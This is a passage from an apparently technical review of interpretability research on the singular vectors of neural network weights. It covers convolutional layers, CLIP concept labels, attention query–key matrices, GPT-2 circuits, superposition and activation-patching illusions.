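Image networks have no vocabulary to project singular vectors onto. Their main layers are convolutions, which we must convert to matrices before computing their singular vectors. A convolutional layer slides d small filters over an input with c channels. Each filter has c × k × k weights and produces one number for every k × k patch of the input.

*The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of writing a convolutional layer as a matrix. One flattens each of the d filters into a row, which gives a d × ck² matrix that acts on each patch separately, where c is the number of input channels and k is the filter width. The other treats the whole image as a single vector and repeats every filter at every position. For a layer with 32 filters of 3 × 3 weights and one-channel images of 28 × 28 pixels, the first matrix is 32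 × 9 and the second is 21,632 × 784. In the second convolutional layer of VGG-16, the first matrix has 64 singular values and the second has about 3.2 million.

They choose the smaller matrix because the layer treats every patch the same way, so repeating the filters only hides its structure. Across three families of networks, a quality measure based on the spectrum of the weights also predicted test accuracy better with the smaller matrix.

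However, the smaller matrix gives the layer's gain on a single patch, while the larger one gives its gain on the whole input. A one-dimensional filter (1, 1, 1) has a gain of √3 on a single patch, but it multiplies a long constant signal by almost 3, because overlapping patches share their inputs. The smaller matrix therefore shows which patches the layer responds to most strongly, but its top read direction need not match the patches of the image that the layer amplifies most.

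To label a read direction v, Praggastis and colleagues compute σvᵀx for every patch x and display the results as a heat map. They average these values over each image's patches to get one "signal" per image. A direction counts as significant for a class if its signal exceeds a threshold for most (usually 75 per cent) of the images in that class. Directions significant for many classes should represent general features, while those significant for few classes should represent specific ones.

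In a small network trained on MNIST, this selected ten directions in the second convolutional layer. One group was significant for all ten digits. Another direction responded to large black areas, most strongly to those just left of a white stroke, and a third to mostly white patches with narrow black edges. These directions seem to separate images partly by how much of the image is background. The next layer had directions for an S-curve and a figure eight. In the seventh convolutional layer of VGG-16, artificial images optimised to excite the directions had softer edges for living things than for vehicles.

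This approach labels a direction by the real inputs that activate it, so it doesn't rely on gain alone. Praggastis and colleagues note that averaging over an image loses the location and concentration of a signal, and that optimised images can smear a feature that is local in real ones. Their analysis also focuses on positive signals, so the labels mostly describe one end of each direction.

Davis Brown later compared these results with those of Millidge and Black. In VGG-16, too, the top singular direction was consistently harder to interpret than the others. It tended to represent something like a fur or hair texture, which is common to many ImageNet classes, much as very frequent tokens appear in most texts. His impression was that singular directions were sometimes clearer than individual neurons, but he did not count how often.

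### Connecting the vectors of successive layers

A singular vector may be easier to understand from its neighbours. Meller and Berkouk (2023), in *Singular Value Representation*, draw a network as a graph in which each node is one term σuvᵀ of a weight matrix. The edge between node i in one layer and node j in the next has weight

(vⱼᵀuᵢ)²,

where uᵢ is the write direction in the first layer and vⱼ the read direction in the next. A weight of one means that the second layer reads exactly what the first layer writes.

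For two random directions in n dimensions, the average weight is 1/n, and n times the weight approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Meller and Berkouk use this distribution to decide which edges to draw. In their first example, they set the threshold at the weight that only 15 per cent of random pairs would reach. For layers of 40 neurons, the threshold is about 0.052, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.23. This is lenient, since about 240 of the 1,600 possible edges between two such layers would pass by chance.

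The example is a bias-free ReLU network with three hidden layers of 40 neurons, trained on MNIST to 94 per cent accuracy. Before training, the connections between directions looked random. Afterwards, the directions with large gains were strongly connected from layer to layer, while those with small gains still looked randomly connected. Removing the small-gain directions changed accuracy by no more than about 1 per cent.

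In a balanced linear network, each write direction would match exactly one read direction in the next layer, except where singular values are tied. In the trained ReLU network, the leading write directions matched the leading read directions as a group, so the layers shared a subspace more clearly than they shared individual vectors. This is another reason to be careful about naming vectors one at a time.

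Meller and Berkouk measured the size of this block in networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. They varied the width n of the hidden layers and looked for the block whose total edge weight most exceeded the value expected by chance. Once the layers were wide enough, the block hardly grew with n. Accuracy rose from 81 per cent at n = 5 to 87 per cent at about n = 40 and then stopped improving, although the network used far fewer than 40 dimensions at that width. Extra width may make training easier even if the final network doesn't use it.

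For convolutional layers, they unfold the weights as Praggastis and colleagues do. A small K × K filter then links each pair of nodes, and the edge weight is the sum of its squared entries. In VGG networks, they found one dominant connection running through several deep layers. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, can produce strong connections between directions with almost no gain, so an edge can be highly significant even though hardly any signal passes through it.

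The graph leaves out the nonlinearity, the gains and the data. We can use it to show that two directions belong together, but not to name either of them.

### Describing CLIP's directions with concepts

CLIP learns to map images and their captions to nearby vectors in one shared space. Words can therefore label directions in its image encoder, although the encoder itself never produces text. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, use this to label the singular vectors of OV matrices in the last four layers of a CLIP model with 24 layers. Each layer has 16 heads of rank 64, which makes 4,096 write directions. (Their matrices multiply row vectors, so they call these the right singular vectors.)

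They first project a write direction into the shared space. The simplest label would be the concepts whose text vectors are most similar to it, but this gives a list of near-synonyms and misses the rest of the vector. A direction for "red apple" might be labelled only "red". They therefore write the direction as a sum of a few concepts with non-negative weights, in steps:

1. Choose the concept most similar to the part of the vector not yet explained.
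2. Refit the weights of all chosen concepts.
3. Subtract the fitted sum and repeat, up to a fixed number of concepts.

On its own, this procedure often chooses concepts that are unrelated to each other. Gentile and colleagues add a term to each candidate's score in step 1, equal to a multiple of its average similarity to the concepts already chosen. This makes the explanation more coherent but somewhat less accurate.

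The concepts for one direction were "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and those for another were "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". A third combined "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", which suggests pairs of things in general. Nearest-neighbour lists were the most coherent but reconstructed the directions poorly, even with 50 concepts. The new method reconstructed them much better, though no method reconstructed every vector fully. When Gentile and colleagues replaced all the write directions of the last layer with their reconstructions, accuracy on several image-classification tasks hardly changed.

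That replacement is a good test of whether the concepts preserve the information needed for classification, but it doesn't test whether singular vectors are the best directions to describe, since a flexible sum of 50 concepts might reconstruct other directions equally well. The coherence ratings came from GPT-5-mini, a language model, so they have the same weakness as Millidge and Black's use of GPT-3.

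The edits are more informative. Gentile and colleagues evaluated them on Waterbirds, a test in which birds appear against the wrong background, such as a land bird over water. They used a language model to pick out the directions whose concepts described backgrounds, then set the singular values of those directions to zero. They compared this with removing the same number of singular values at random and with TextSpan, an earlier method that labels whole heads from their activations on images.

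| Version of CLIP | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random singular values removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed (TextSpan) | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The random baseline makes this the best evidence in this section that labels of singular vectors can guide a useful edit. But most of the benefit doesn't depend on the SVD. Removing whole heads gains 20.1 of the 22.7 points on the worst group, and selecting directions within them adds the other 2.6, so background information seems to be concentrated in a few heads.

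Other edits had small effects. Gentile and colleagues removed directions related to nudity and violence, then measured how often the model returned safe images for unsafe captions. This rose from 29.3 to 29.5 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent for Safe-CLIP, a model trained for the purpose. With unsafe images as queries, it rose from 38.9 to 40.4 per cent. Strengthening task-relevant directions and weakening the others raised classification accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points on three datasets, whereas random scaling lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

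They also fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets or birds, which left the write directions of its heads almost unchanged. But the leading directions in the SVD of the difference between the new and old weights matched concepts such as "alpine flowers" for the flower dataset and "english bulldog" for pets. Subtracting the old weights removes everything the two models share, including whatever remains of the random initial weights, so the singular vectors of the difference are more closely related to the new task than those of either matrix.

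## Singular vectors of attention's query–key matrix

An attention head decides where to look by giving each pair of tokens a score. Let r be the vector of the attending token, s the vector of a token it might attend to, and Ω = W_QᵀW_K the head's QK matrix. Leaving biases aside, the score is

rᵀΩs = σ₁(u₁ᵀr)(v₁ᵀs) + σ₂(u₂ᵀr)(v₂ᵀs) + …

Each singular pair contributes one term to the attention score, which is the product of the attending token's component along u, the attended token's component along v, and the gain. A term is large only if both components are substantial. A GPT-2 head has at most 64 terms, which add up to the score exactly, and no nonlinearity is applied before they are summed. This makes the QK matrix better suited to the SVD than an MLP's input matrix.

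The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. Adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. For example, let Ω = diag(3, 1) and r = (1, 2), with two tokens to attend to, (5, 1) and (5, 0). Their scores are 17 and 15. The first singular pair contributes 15 to both scores, so it has no effect on the attention weights. The second pair contributes 2 to the first score and 0 to the second, which puts 88 per cent of the attention on the first token (ignoring the constant that attention divides scores by).

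*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) therefore decomposes a token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. Because the score is linear in s, this difference, called *relative attention*, is also an exact sum of one term per singular pair. It is positive whenever a token receives more than an equal share of the attention, because the token's exponentiated score then exceeds the average of the others' exponentiated scores, which is at least the exponential of their average score.

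Biases add three terms:

(W_Q r + b_Q)ᵀ(W_K s + b_K) = rᵀΩs + rᵀW_Qᵀb_K + b_QᵀW_K s + b_Qᵀb_K.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) and *Beyond Components* both absorb these terms into the matrix by giving each token an extra coordinate that always equals one. The enlarged matrix still has rank at most 64. The second and fourth terms are the same for every attended token, so the key bias b_K never affects attention, but it does change the enlarged matrix's singular vectors. These vectors also depend on the value chosen for the extra coordinate. Setting it to 10 and dividing the bias entries accordingly would change them while leaving the scores the same.

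### A head with known features

The sum is exact for any matrix, so it doesn't show that the singular vectors mean anything. To test whether they do, Franco and colleagues built a toy model in which they could see the features directly.

Each token is a sum of features with random strengths, and the model has to store 20 features in 10 dimensions. It learns the feature directions by training to recover the strengths from the token. Without an attention head, the features form ten pairs of opposite directions, one pair per dimension, so they are isotropic.

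Franco and colleagues then add an attention head and train it together with the features. The head should attend when one chosen feature is present in the attending token and another in the attended token. After training, Ω has a single large singular value, whose left singular vector lies along the first feature and whose right singular vector lies along the second. The two features have also become orthogonal to all the others.

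The result extends to more features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs for the head to detect, all 40 relevant features aligned with singular vectors, and the gains followed each pair's importance in the training targets. In a smaller run with four pairs, the most important pair aligned at about step 1,500 and the next at about step 4,000. Alignment persisted across changes to the number of features, the size of the head, the context length and the random seed. It failed when each feature occurred in fewer than about 4 per cent of tokens, because relevant pairs were then rare. When the head had to detect more pairs than it had dimensions, the least important pairs shared the singular pair with the smallest gain.

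### The whitened-feature theorem

Put all the features that can occur in the attending token into the columns of X, and those that can occur in the attended token into the columns of Y. Write Σ_X = XXᵀ and Σ_Y = YYᵀ, and suppose that both are invertible. An ideal head for the pair x₁ and y₁ would satisfy

xᵢᵀΩyⱼ = 1 if i = j = 1, and 0 otherwise.

With more features than dimensions, usually no matrix does this. The least-squares solution is

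Ω = (Σ_X⁻¹x₁)(Σ_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ,

which has rank one and singular vectors along Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and Σ_Y⁻¹y₁. Franco and colleagues call these whitened features, although the factor is the full inverse and not the inverse square root. If features occur independently and with equal probability, Σ_X is proportional to the covariance of the tokens, so the singular vector is a filter and the feature x₁ is its pattern.

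For example, suppose two features in two dimensions are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Then Σ_X⁻¹x₁ = (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to x₂ and 37 degrees away from x₁. The head detects x₁ along this direction because x₂ then has no effect on the measurement. Multiplying the singular vector by Σ_X undoes the whitening and recovers x₁ exactly.

The theorem concerns a student head trained to imitate the attention weights of a teacher head, whose matrix is a positive multiple of the one above. The student's loss is lowest when its weights always equal the teacher's. Equal softmax outputs mean that the two sets of scores differ only by a constant, so for any two attended tokens

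rᵀ(Ω − Ω_teacher)(sⱼ − s₁) = 0.

If we multiply on the left by r and on the right by (sⱼ − s₁)ᵀ, then average over the data, Ω − Ω_teacher is between two invertible matrices, so the product is zero only if Ω = Ω_teacher.

This proves that training recovers the teacher's matrix, but the matrix has the whitened form because the teacher was defined that way. The least-squares argument gives an independent reason to expect that form. Neither argument fully applies to the toy model, whose attention targets come from the feature strengths themselves, and a head usually can't reproduce those targets exactly.

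If the features are isotropic, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity and the singular vectors align exactly with x₁ and y₁. With several feature pairs, the features must also be nearly orthogonal, because singular vectors are orthogonal. Franco and colleagues prove, for a small case with the head held fixed, that a penalty on interference pushes a second feature to be orthogonal to the first, provided this doesn't increase the attention loss. In the toy model, the penalty comes from having to reconstruct the features. A language model has no explicit loss of this kind, so it may leave more of its features correlated.

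### When features are correlated

To measure departures from isotropy, write Σ_X = (N/D)(I + E_X) for N features in D dimensions. The largest singular value of E_X, written ‖E_X‖, is zero for isotropic features. Franco and colleagues prove that the angle θ between a singular vector and its feature satisfies

sin θ < τ/(1 − τ), where τ = 4‖E_X‖‖E_Y‖ + 2‖E_X‖ + 2‖E_Y‖,

if both norms are below 1/2 and τ is below 1. When both norms are 0.05, the angle is at most about 15 degrees. Once both exceed about 0.11, the bound allows any angle.

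Real features are much further from isotropic than this. Using sparse autoencoder dictionaries as stand-ins for GPT-2's features, Franco and colleagues found that ‖E_X‖ ranged from 10 to 55 across layers. The bound is therefore uninformative for GPT-2, so they tested high values of ‖E_X‖ experimentally. They froze 20 isotropic features in 10 dimensions, stretched them along one random direction until ‖E_X‖ reached 50, and trained only the head. With ‖E_X‖ near 50, the mean cosine similarity between relevant features and their best-matching singular vectors was still above 0.75.

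That is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure takes the best match among ten orthogonal vectors, and by my calculation ten randomly oriented orthogonal vectors would score about 0.61 on average. The relevant features were also exactly orthogonal before the stretching, so the test covers only one kind of correlation.

Undoing the whitening improved the match considerably, as the theorem predicts. But this comparison is hard to interpret at the highest levels, because multiplying by Σ_X turns almost any vector towards the stretched direction, and the stretching has already turned the features the same way. With ‖E_X‖ = 50, even a typical random vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to a typical feature after this multiplication, so the improvement at lower levels is better evidence.

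### Sparse attention decomposition

Nobody knows the true features of a language model in advance, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of features aligning with singular vectors. If a head attends because of a few features, and those features lie along singular vectors, only a few singular pairs should contribute much to the relative attention. They call this *sparse attention decomposition*. In the toy model, it appeared during training when relevant features were present and was much weaker when they were absent.

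Their measure of sparsity is

S = (average absolute contribution)² / (average squared contribution).

For 64 singular pairs, S is 1 if all contributions have the same size and 1/64 if only one is non-zero.

The test on language models uses indirect-object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Franco and colleagues used one such prompt to follow twelve heads of Pythia-160M through training. Earlier work had shown that these heads take part in the task. On average, their contributions became much sparser during training, although some heads changed little.

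A few large gains could make any decomposition look sparse. To rule this out, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the gains, and the fall in S disappeared. The trained directions must therefore fit the tokens better than random ones do. But the rotated matrix is a different matrix, which gives the tokens different scores. A stricter control would keep Ω fixed and split its score in other ways. For any orthogonal matrix Q, the columns aₖ of US^(1/2)Q and bₖ of VS^(1/2)Q satisfy

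rᵀΩs = Σₖ (aₖᵀr)(bₖᵀs),

so there are many exact decompositions to compare with the SVD.

Franco and colleagues also count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach the full relative attention. In Pythia, the count is typically between one and four and falls during training. In GPT-2, on 128 prompts, it is also small for most heads. I put less weight on these counts than on S because positive and negative contributions can cancel. If the contributions are 5, 4, −4 and −3, their total is 2 and the count is one, even though all four are large. If 64 contributions were drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero and their total was positive, the three largest would typically be enough to reach it.

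The largest contributions in Pythia often came from singular pairs with some of the smallest gains. As in MLP matrices, large inputs can make up for a small gain, though here the attended tokens must also differ along v. The data-weighted SVD extends to this case. If r and s are independent, with second-moment matrices C_r and C_s, then

E[(rᵀΩs)²] = trace(C_rΩC_sΩᵀ) = ‖C_r^(1/2) Ω C_s^(1/2)‖²_F.

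The SVD of the matrix on the right therefore ranks pairs by their effect on real scores. Using the covariance for C_s removes what all attended tokens share.

None of these experiments observed features in a language model. Alignment predicts sparse contributions, but sparsity could have another cause. Franco and colleagues point out that some singular vectors might match directions that many features partly point along, rather than individual features. A random rotation would destroy that kind of match too. Franco and colleagues rely on earlier studies for evidence that the directions are interpretable and affect behaviour.

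### Rotary position encoding

Many recent language models, including Pythia, use rotary position encoding. It divides the coordinates of W_Q r and W_K s into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When two tokens are t positions apart, their score is

rᵀW_QᵀR_tW_K s,

where R_t is a rotation that depends only on t. A head therefore has a separate QK matrix for each distance. At any one distance the score is still an exact sum over singular pairs, but comparing tokens at different distances involves different sets of singular pairs.

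Franco and colleagues added rotary encoding to their toy model, using contexts of 16 tokens and a ten-dimensional head whose five pairs of coordinates each rotated at a different speed. Over 15 positions, the slowest pair rotated about 22 degrees and the fastest made more than two full turns. The model represented features whose importance didn't depend on position in the three slowest pairs. It represented a feature pair with a position-dependent target in the coordinates that rotated at the matching speed. The singular vectors for distance zero aligned with both kinds of feature.

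The slow pairs of coordinates change little over 16 positions, which helps explain why one matrix was enough. A real context can be thousands of tokens long, so it is safer to use the matrix for the distance at which the head attends.

### How heads communicate

Tracing information between heads gives more direct evidence from real models. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object. *Duplicate-token heads* detect that "John" has occurred twice, *inhibition heads* use this to reduce attention to "John", and *name-mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Head 8.6 means head 6 in layer 8, counting from zero.

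Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, asked whether such a signal travels along a few directions that one could find in the weights. They took the SVD of the OV matrix of each inhibition head and checked how strongly each term feeds into the QK matrix of name-mover head 9.9. For a term with write direction u, their measure reduces to

‖Ωᵀu‖ / ‖Ω‖_F.

This measure is large when u lies mostly along left singular vectors of Ω with large gains. A random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would score about 0.036. The measure was too noisy to pick out the known connections when applied to whole heads, but it showed clear outliers when applied to single terms. One term of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's terms.

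They then deleted single terms and measured the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the wrong one. Deleting an inhibition head's highest-scoring term usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though it had little effect for head 7.3. When they instead kept only one term per inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 with the term that matched the name mover and to 0.04 with the term that had the largest gain, so a term's gain was a poor guide to its role.

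The direction is also interpretable, because it represents position in the sentence. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with multiples of a single write direction, on 200 prompts with the names in either order. Moving one way along the direction suppressed attention to the first name, and moving the other way suppressed attention to the second, whatever the names were. Random heads and unrelated directions had no such effect.

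Interventions on a subspace can mislead by activating a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues exchanged the inhibition signals between nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one, but changed its choice in only 35 per cent of cases. The corresponding figures for a direction optimised for the task were 111.5 and 45.1 per cent. The singular vectors thus work nearly as well as the optimised direction without any training, but they don't fully control the answer.

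The same signals help the model keep track of longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing one. Setting the inhibition signals along three write directions raised accuracy on three-object lists from 64 to 86 per cent. Choosing the settings required knowing the position of the correct answer, so the intervention shows what the directions control but is not a practical way to improve the model. With nine or ten objects, the regions corresponding to each position became small and fragmented.

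They found no similar outliers for connections in which the output of a head that attends to the previous token enters the keys of a head that continues repeated sequences. Their measure might miss some connections because it favours large gains. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) raise this objection in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, and instead compare the subspaces that two heads write to and read from, ignoring the gains. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures have rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3 per cent on either measure, the correlations are only −0.25 to 0.19, so the choice of measure matters most for the connections that researchers would investigate first. Yamagiwa and colleagues recovered the known connections more clearly with their measure than with the whole-head version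 of the older one.

### Tracing a circuit from the QK matrix

Franco and Crovella decompose the QK matrix itself, separately for each input. For a head that puts more than half of its attention on one token, they add the singular pairs' contributions to the attention score, largest first, until the sum reaches the full score. This usually takes 20 or fewer of the 64 pairs, and often only two or three. They then calculate how much each earlier head wrote along the selected directions, keep the heads responsible for at least 70 per cent of the total, and repeat the process from those heads.

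The number of selected pairs depends on what the head does. On 256 indirect-object prompts, a head that attends to the previous token used mainly one pair, inhibition head 8.6 consistently used about six, and duplicate-token head 3.0 used many. A head that checks whether two tokens are identical has to compare them along many directions, so there may be no small set of features. If its QK matrix were close to a multiple of the identity, its individual singular vectors would also be arbitrary.

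The trace started from three name movers and recovered much of the known circuit. Its most frequent connections linked 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 known heads it could have found. The other ten could be false positives or heads that earlier researchers had missed. When Franco and Crovella used the whole stream vectors without selecting singular pairs, the trace lacked most of the known heads.

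Each connection was tested by removing the selected part of an earlier head's output or adding a second copy of it. As a control, the same edits were made using singular pairs of the later head that the method had not selected. Removing the selected part nearly always reduced the model's preference for the correct name, and doubling it increased that preference. Most of these edits changed the length of the stream vector by less than 1 per cent.

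Removing positive contributions is expected to lower the later head's score, because the method chose them for raising it. The effect on the final answer is stronger evidence, because later layers could have been unaffected by the change or compensated for it. In one set of tests, removing signals just before name mover 9.6 lowered its attention scores but improved the model's answers, apparently because later layers more than compensated.

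### Several functions in one head

*Beyond Components* studies which singular directions are needed for a whole task. Its learned masks scale the singular values of every head's QK and OV matrices and of both matrices in every MLP. The extra constant coordinate handles the biases in all of these matrices, and each OV matrix also includes an equal share of the layer's output bias.

The mask is trained to keep few directions while preserving the original model's predictions. For the OV and MLP matrices, activations from an altered prompt replace what the mask removes, so the mask needs to keep a direction only if it carries information specific to the real prompt. For the QK matrix, the mask only scales each singular pair, because mixing in a second set of scores before the softmax could produce misleading attention.

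| Task for GPT-2 small | Directions kept | Accuracy with mask | Accuracy without | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 9% | 70% | 79% | 77% |
| Pronoun gender | 3% | 75% | 77% | 86% |
| Larger number | 5% | not reported | not reported | 33% |

Keeping a small share of the directions preserves most of the model's behaviour on the first two tasks. The result on the number task is less convincing, although several numbers can be correct, so an exact match is a demanding test. The learned masks reproduced the model's predictions better than random masks or masks that kept the largest singular values.

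*Beyond Components* then examines the directions with high mask values in name-mover head 9.6. One separates names from actions, with average activations of 3.5 for names and −4.4 for words such as "went" and "gave". Another responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. The top direction responds to the first token of the prompt 20 to 25 times more strongly than to later tokens. Heads often attend to the first token when there is nothing useful to copy, so this direction may direct attention there by default rather than carry information about the sentence.

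These are plausible signs of separate functions within one head, but the labels come from activations on example prompts. The paper acknowledges that its masks don't fully establish what each direction causes. The masks also only strengthen or weaken existing singular vectors, so they would miss a function that uses a mixture of several.

### Why token lists can fail here

The singular vectors of QK matrices may still be meaningful, even though Millidge and Black's token lists didn't work for them. An attention head never writes its QK directions to the residual stream, so training puts no direct pressure on them to align with the words the model predicts. A direction may respond to a token's position, or to whether a name has already occurred, and a list of words couldn't express either.

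One can still label such a direction by the tokens that activate it in context. Franco and Crovella took the 12 right singular vectors that name mover 9.9 used most often and measured how much of each token's vector lay in the space they span. For each token, they used the vector that reaches the head in layer 9, not the unembedding vector. This measure cleanly separated names from other words.

Whitening could also make token lists harder to read. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and are the only two in a plane. The filter that detects one and ignores the other has a cosine similarity of only 0.44 to the feature it detects, because it has to be orthogonal to the other. Multiplying each singular vector by the covariance of its inputs before projecting it to tokens would test whether this explains the failure.

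## When meaningful directions overlap or outnumber the dimensions

When features are in superposition, a layer's singular vectors can match few of them, even if the layer is exactly linear, with isotropic inputs and well-separated gains. This is because the SVD gives only orthogonal directions, and no more of them than the rank of W.

Networks can use superposition because few features occur at once. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.036. If 30 features with random directions are present at strength 1, they add noise of about √(30/768), or 0.2, to a measurement along another random direction. A later nonlinearity with a threshold can filter out noise of that size.

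### Three features in a plane

Take three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Suppose a layer measures each feature and writes the result back along the same direction. Then

W = f₁f₁ᵀ + f₂f₂ᵀ + f₃f₃ᵀ = 1.5 I.

Both gains equal 1.5, so every orthonormal basis of the plane gives a valid SVD. No two of the three features are at right angles, so each such basis can contain at most one of them.

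If the features occur one at a time and equally often, the second-moment matrix is C = I/2, so the data-weighted SVD is just as arbitrary. W doesn't determine the number of features either, because five unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart, each with strength 0.6, also give W = 1.5 I. The features can still be recovered from higher moments of the data. For a unit vector v at angle θ, E[(vᵀx)³] = cos(3θ)/4, which is largest exactly at the three features.

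Singular vectors can fail to match the meaningful directions even when no singular values are tied. If we double the strength of f₁, W becomes diag(2.5, 1.5) and its singular vectors are well determined. The first is f₁, but the second is (0, 1), which is 30 degrees from both f₂ and −f₃. Someone labelling the second vector would find f₂ at one end and f₃ at the other, and might take them for opposites.

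In high dimensions, a layer's singular values and vectors can look random even when the layer handles thousands of meaningful directions. For example, let W be the sum of fᵢfᵢᵀ over 7,680 features, where each fᵢ is a random unit vector in 768 dimensions. The singular values of W spread smoothly from about 4.7 to 17.3, as the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts, and its singular vectors point in random directions. The typical cosine similarity between the top singular vector and a feature is about 0.05, hardly above chance.

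### Singular vectors as averages

Millidge and Black accepted that the SVD can't recover a packing of this kind, but suggested that a singular vector might still be a useful average if the network places related features close together. For a layer of the form above, we can make this precise. The gain along a unit vector v is

vᵀWv = Σᵢ (vᵀfᵢ)²,

so the top singular vector is the direction with the largest total squared cosine similarity to the features.

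When the features form a tight group, this is a good summary. Two features with a cosine similarity of 0.9 give a gain of 1.9 along their average and 0.1 along their difference. The average has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with each feature, so a label such as "fire" could fairly cover both "flame" and "blaze". But the layer tells the two features apart along their difference, and someone reading only the top few vectors would skip that direction because of its low gain.

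When the features in a group are less similar, their average matches each one less closely. With ten features whose pairwise similarities are all 0.5, the average has a gain of 5.5 and a similarity of 0.74 to each feature. The other nine gains all equal 0.5, so the basis for the subspace containing the differences between the features is arbitrary. The three features at 120 degrees add up to zero, so they have no average direction.

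Orthogonality also distorts the averages of separate groups. Suppose two themes lie along directions 60 degrees apart, with strengths 3 and 1. The first singular vector is about 10 degrees from the stronger theme, but the second must be perpendicular to the first, which puts it about 40 degrees from the weaker theme. The suggestion is therefore most convincing for the leading direction of a matrix with one dominant theme. This may be why some attention heads in GPT-2 gave such readable lists.

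### Directions that the model may not use

W can contain a direction that the model doesn't use, because the inputs never vary along it or because later layers don't use the output it produces. The usual test is to intervene on the direction and see whether the model's output changes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this test can also mislead.

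They studied *activation patching*, which takes a measurement from one run of the model and inserts it into another. If h_A and h_B are a layer's activations on prompts A and B, patching along a unit vector v replaces h_B with

h_B + (vᵀh_A − vᵀh_B)v.

Their smallest example is a linear network with three hidden units. It computes h = (x, 0, x) and then y = 2h₂ + h₃, so its output equals its input. The first unit is *disconnected*, since the output doesn't depend on it. The second is *dormant*, since it could change the output but is always zero. Only the third unit passes the input to the output.

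Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third unit. If the original input is 1 and the other input is 5, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, since the other input also gives an output of 5. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the patch transferred it to the dormant unit.

In a real example, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in GPT-2 small that encodes which name comes first in the indirect-object task. They used an optimiser to search the hidden neurons of the layer 8 MLP for the direction that, when patched, best switches the model's answer. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden space are disconnected from its output.

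| Patched | Preference for the correct name removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the MLP activation along one direction removed nearly half of the model's preference, although replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened that preference. Most of the direction's effect disappeared when its disconnected part, which can't affect the output by itself, was removed. In the same test, the effect of the residual-stream direction fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

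Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to adding a single term uvᵀ to a weight matrix. Changing a stored fact with such an edit is therefore weak evidence that the matrix stored the fact, since the edit may have activated a dormant path. They suggest this explains an earlier finding that such edits work whether or not the layer seems to store the fact.

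In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition of an illusion. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-unit network lends some support to the first objection. Split h into its part along v, (x/2, x/2, 0), and the remainder, (x/2, −x/2, x). The first part produces an output of x and the remainder produces zero, so by this accounting the "illusory" direction carries the entire signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions. They answer that in GPT-2 the corresponding rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components. That reply is reasonable, but it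 means that calling the direction illusory depends on treating the boundaries between the model's components as real. In any case, the gap between −8 and 46.7 per cent is a good reason to patch the whole component as a control.

A read direction of W_out with non-zero gain can have a dormant part but not a disconnected one, because it is perpendicular to every direction that W_out maps to zero. In the three-unit network, the second layer's only read direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, with 80 per cent of its squared length on the dormant unit. This direction is also the filter. The pattern is proportional to (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected unit but not the dormant one. Only the third unit appears in both, so comparing the filter with the pattern identifies the working route here without any intervention.

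### A basis from the curvature of the loss

Other decompositions relax the SVD's assumptions in different ways. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, keep orthogonal directions but choose them from the data instead of from W. They collect the layer's input second-moment matrix C and the matching matrix for gradients,

G = E[ggᵀ],

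where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. To compute g, they sample the next token from the model's own predictions, so they need no labels.

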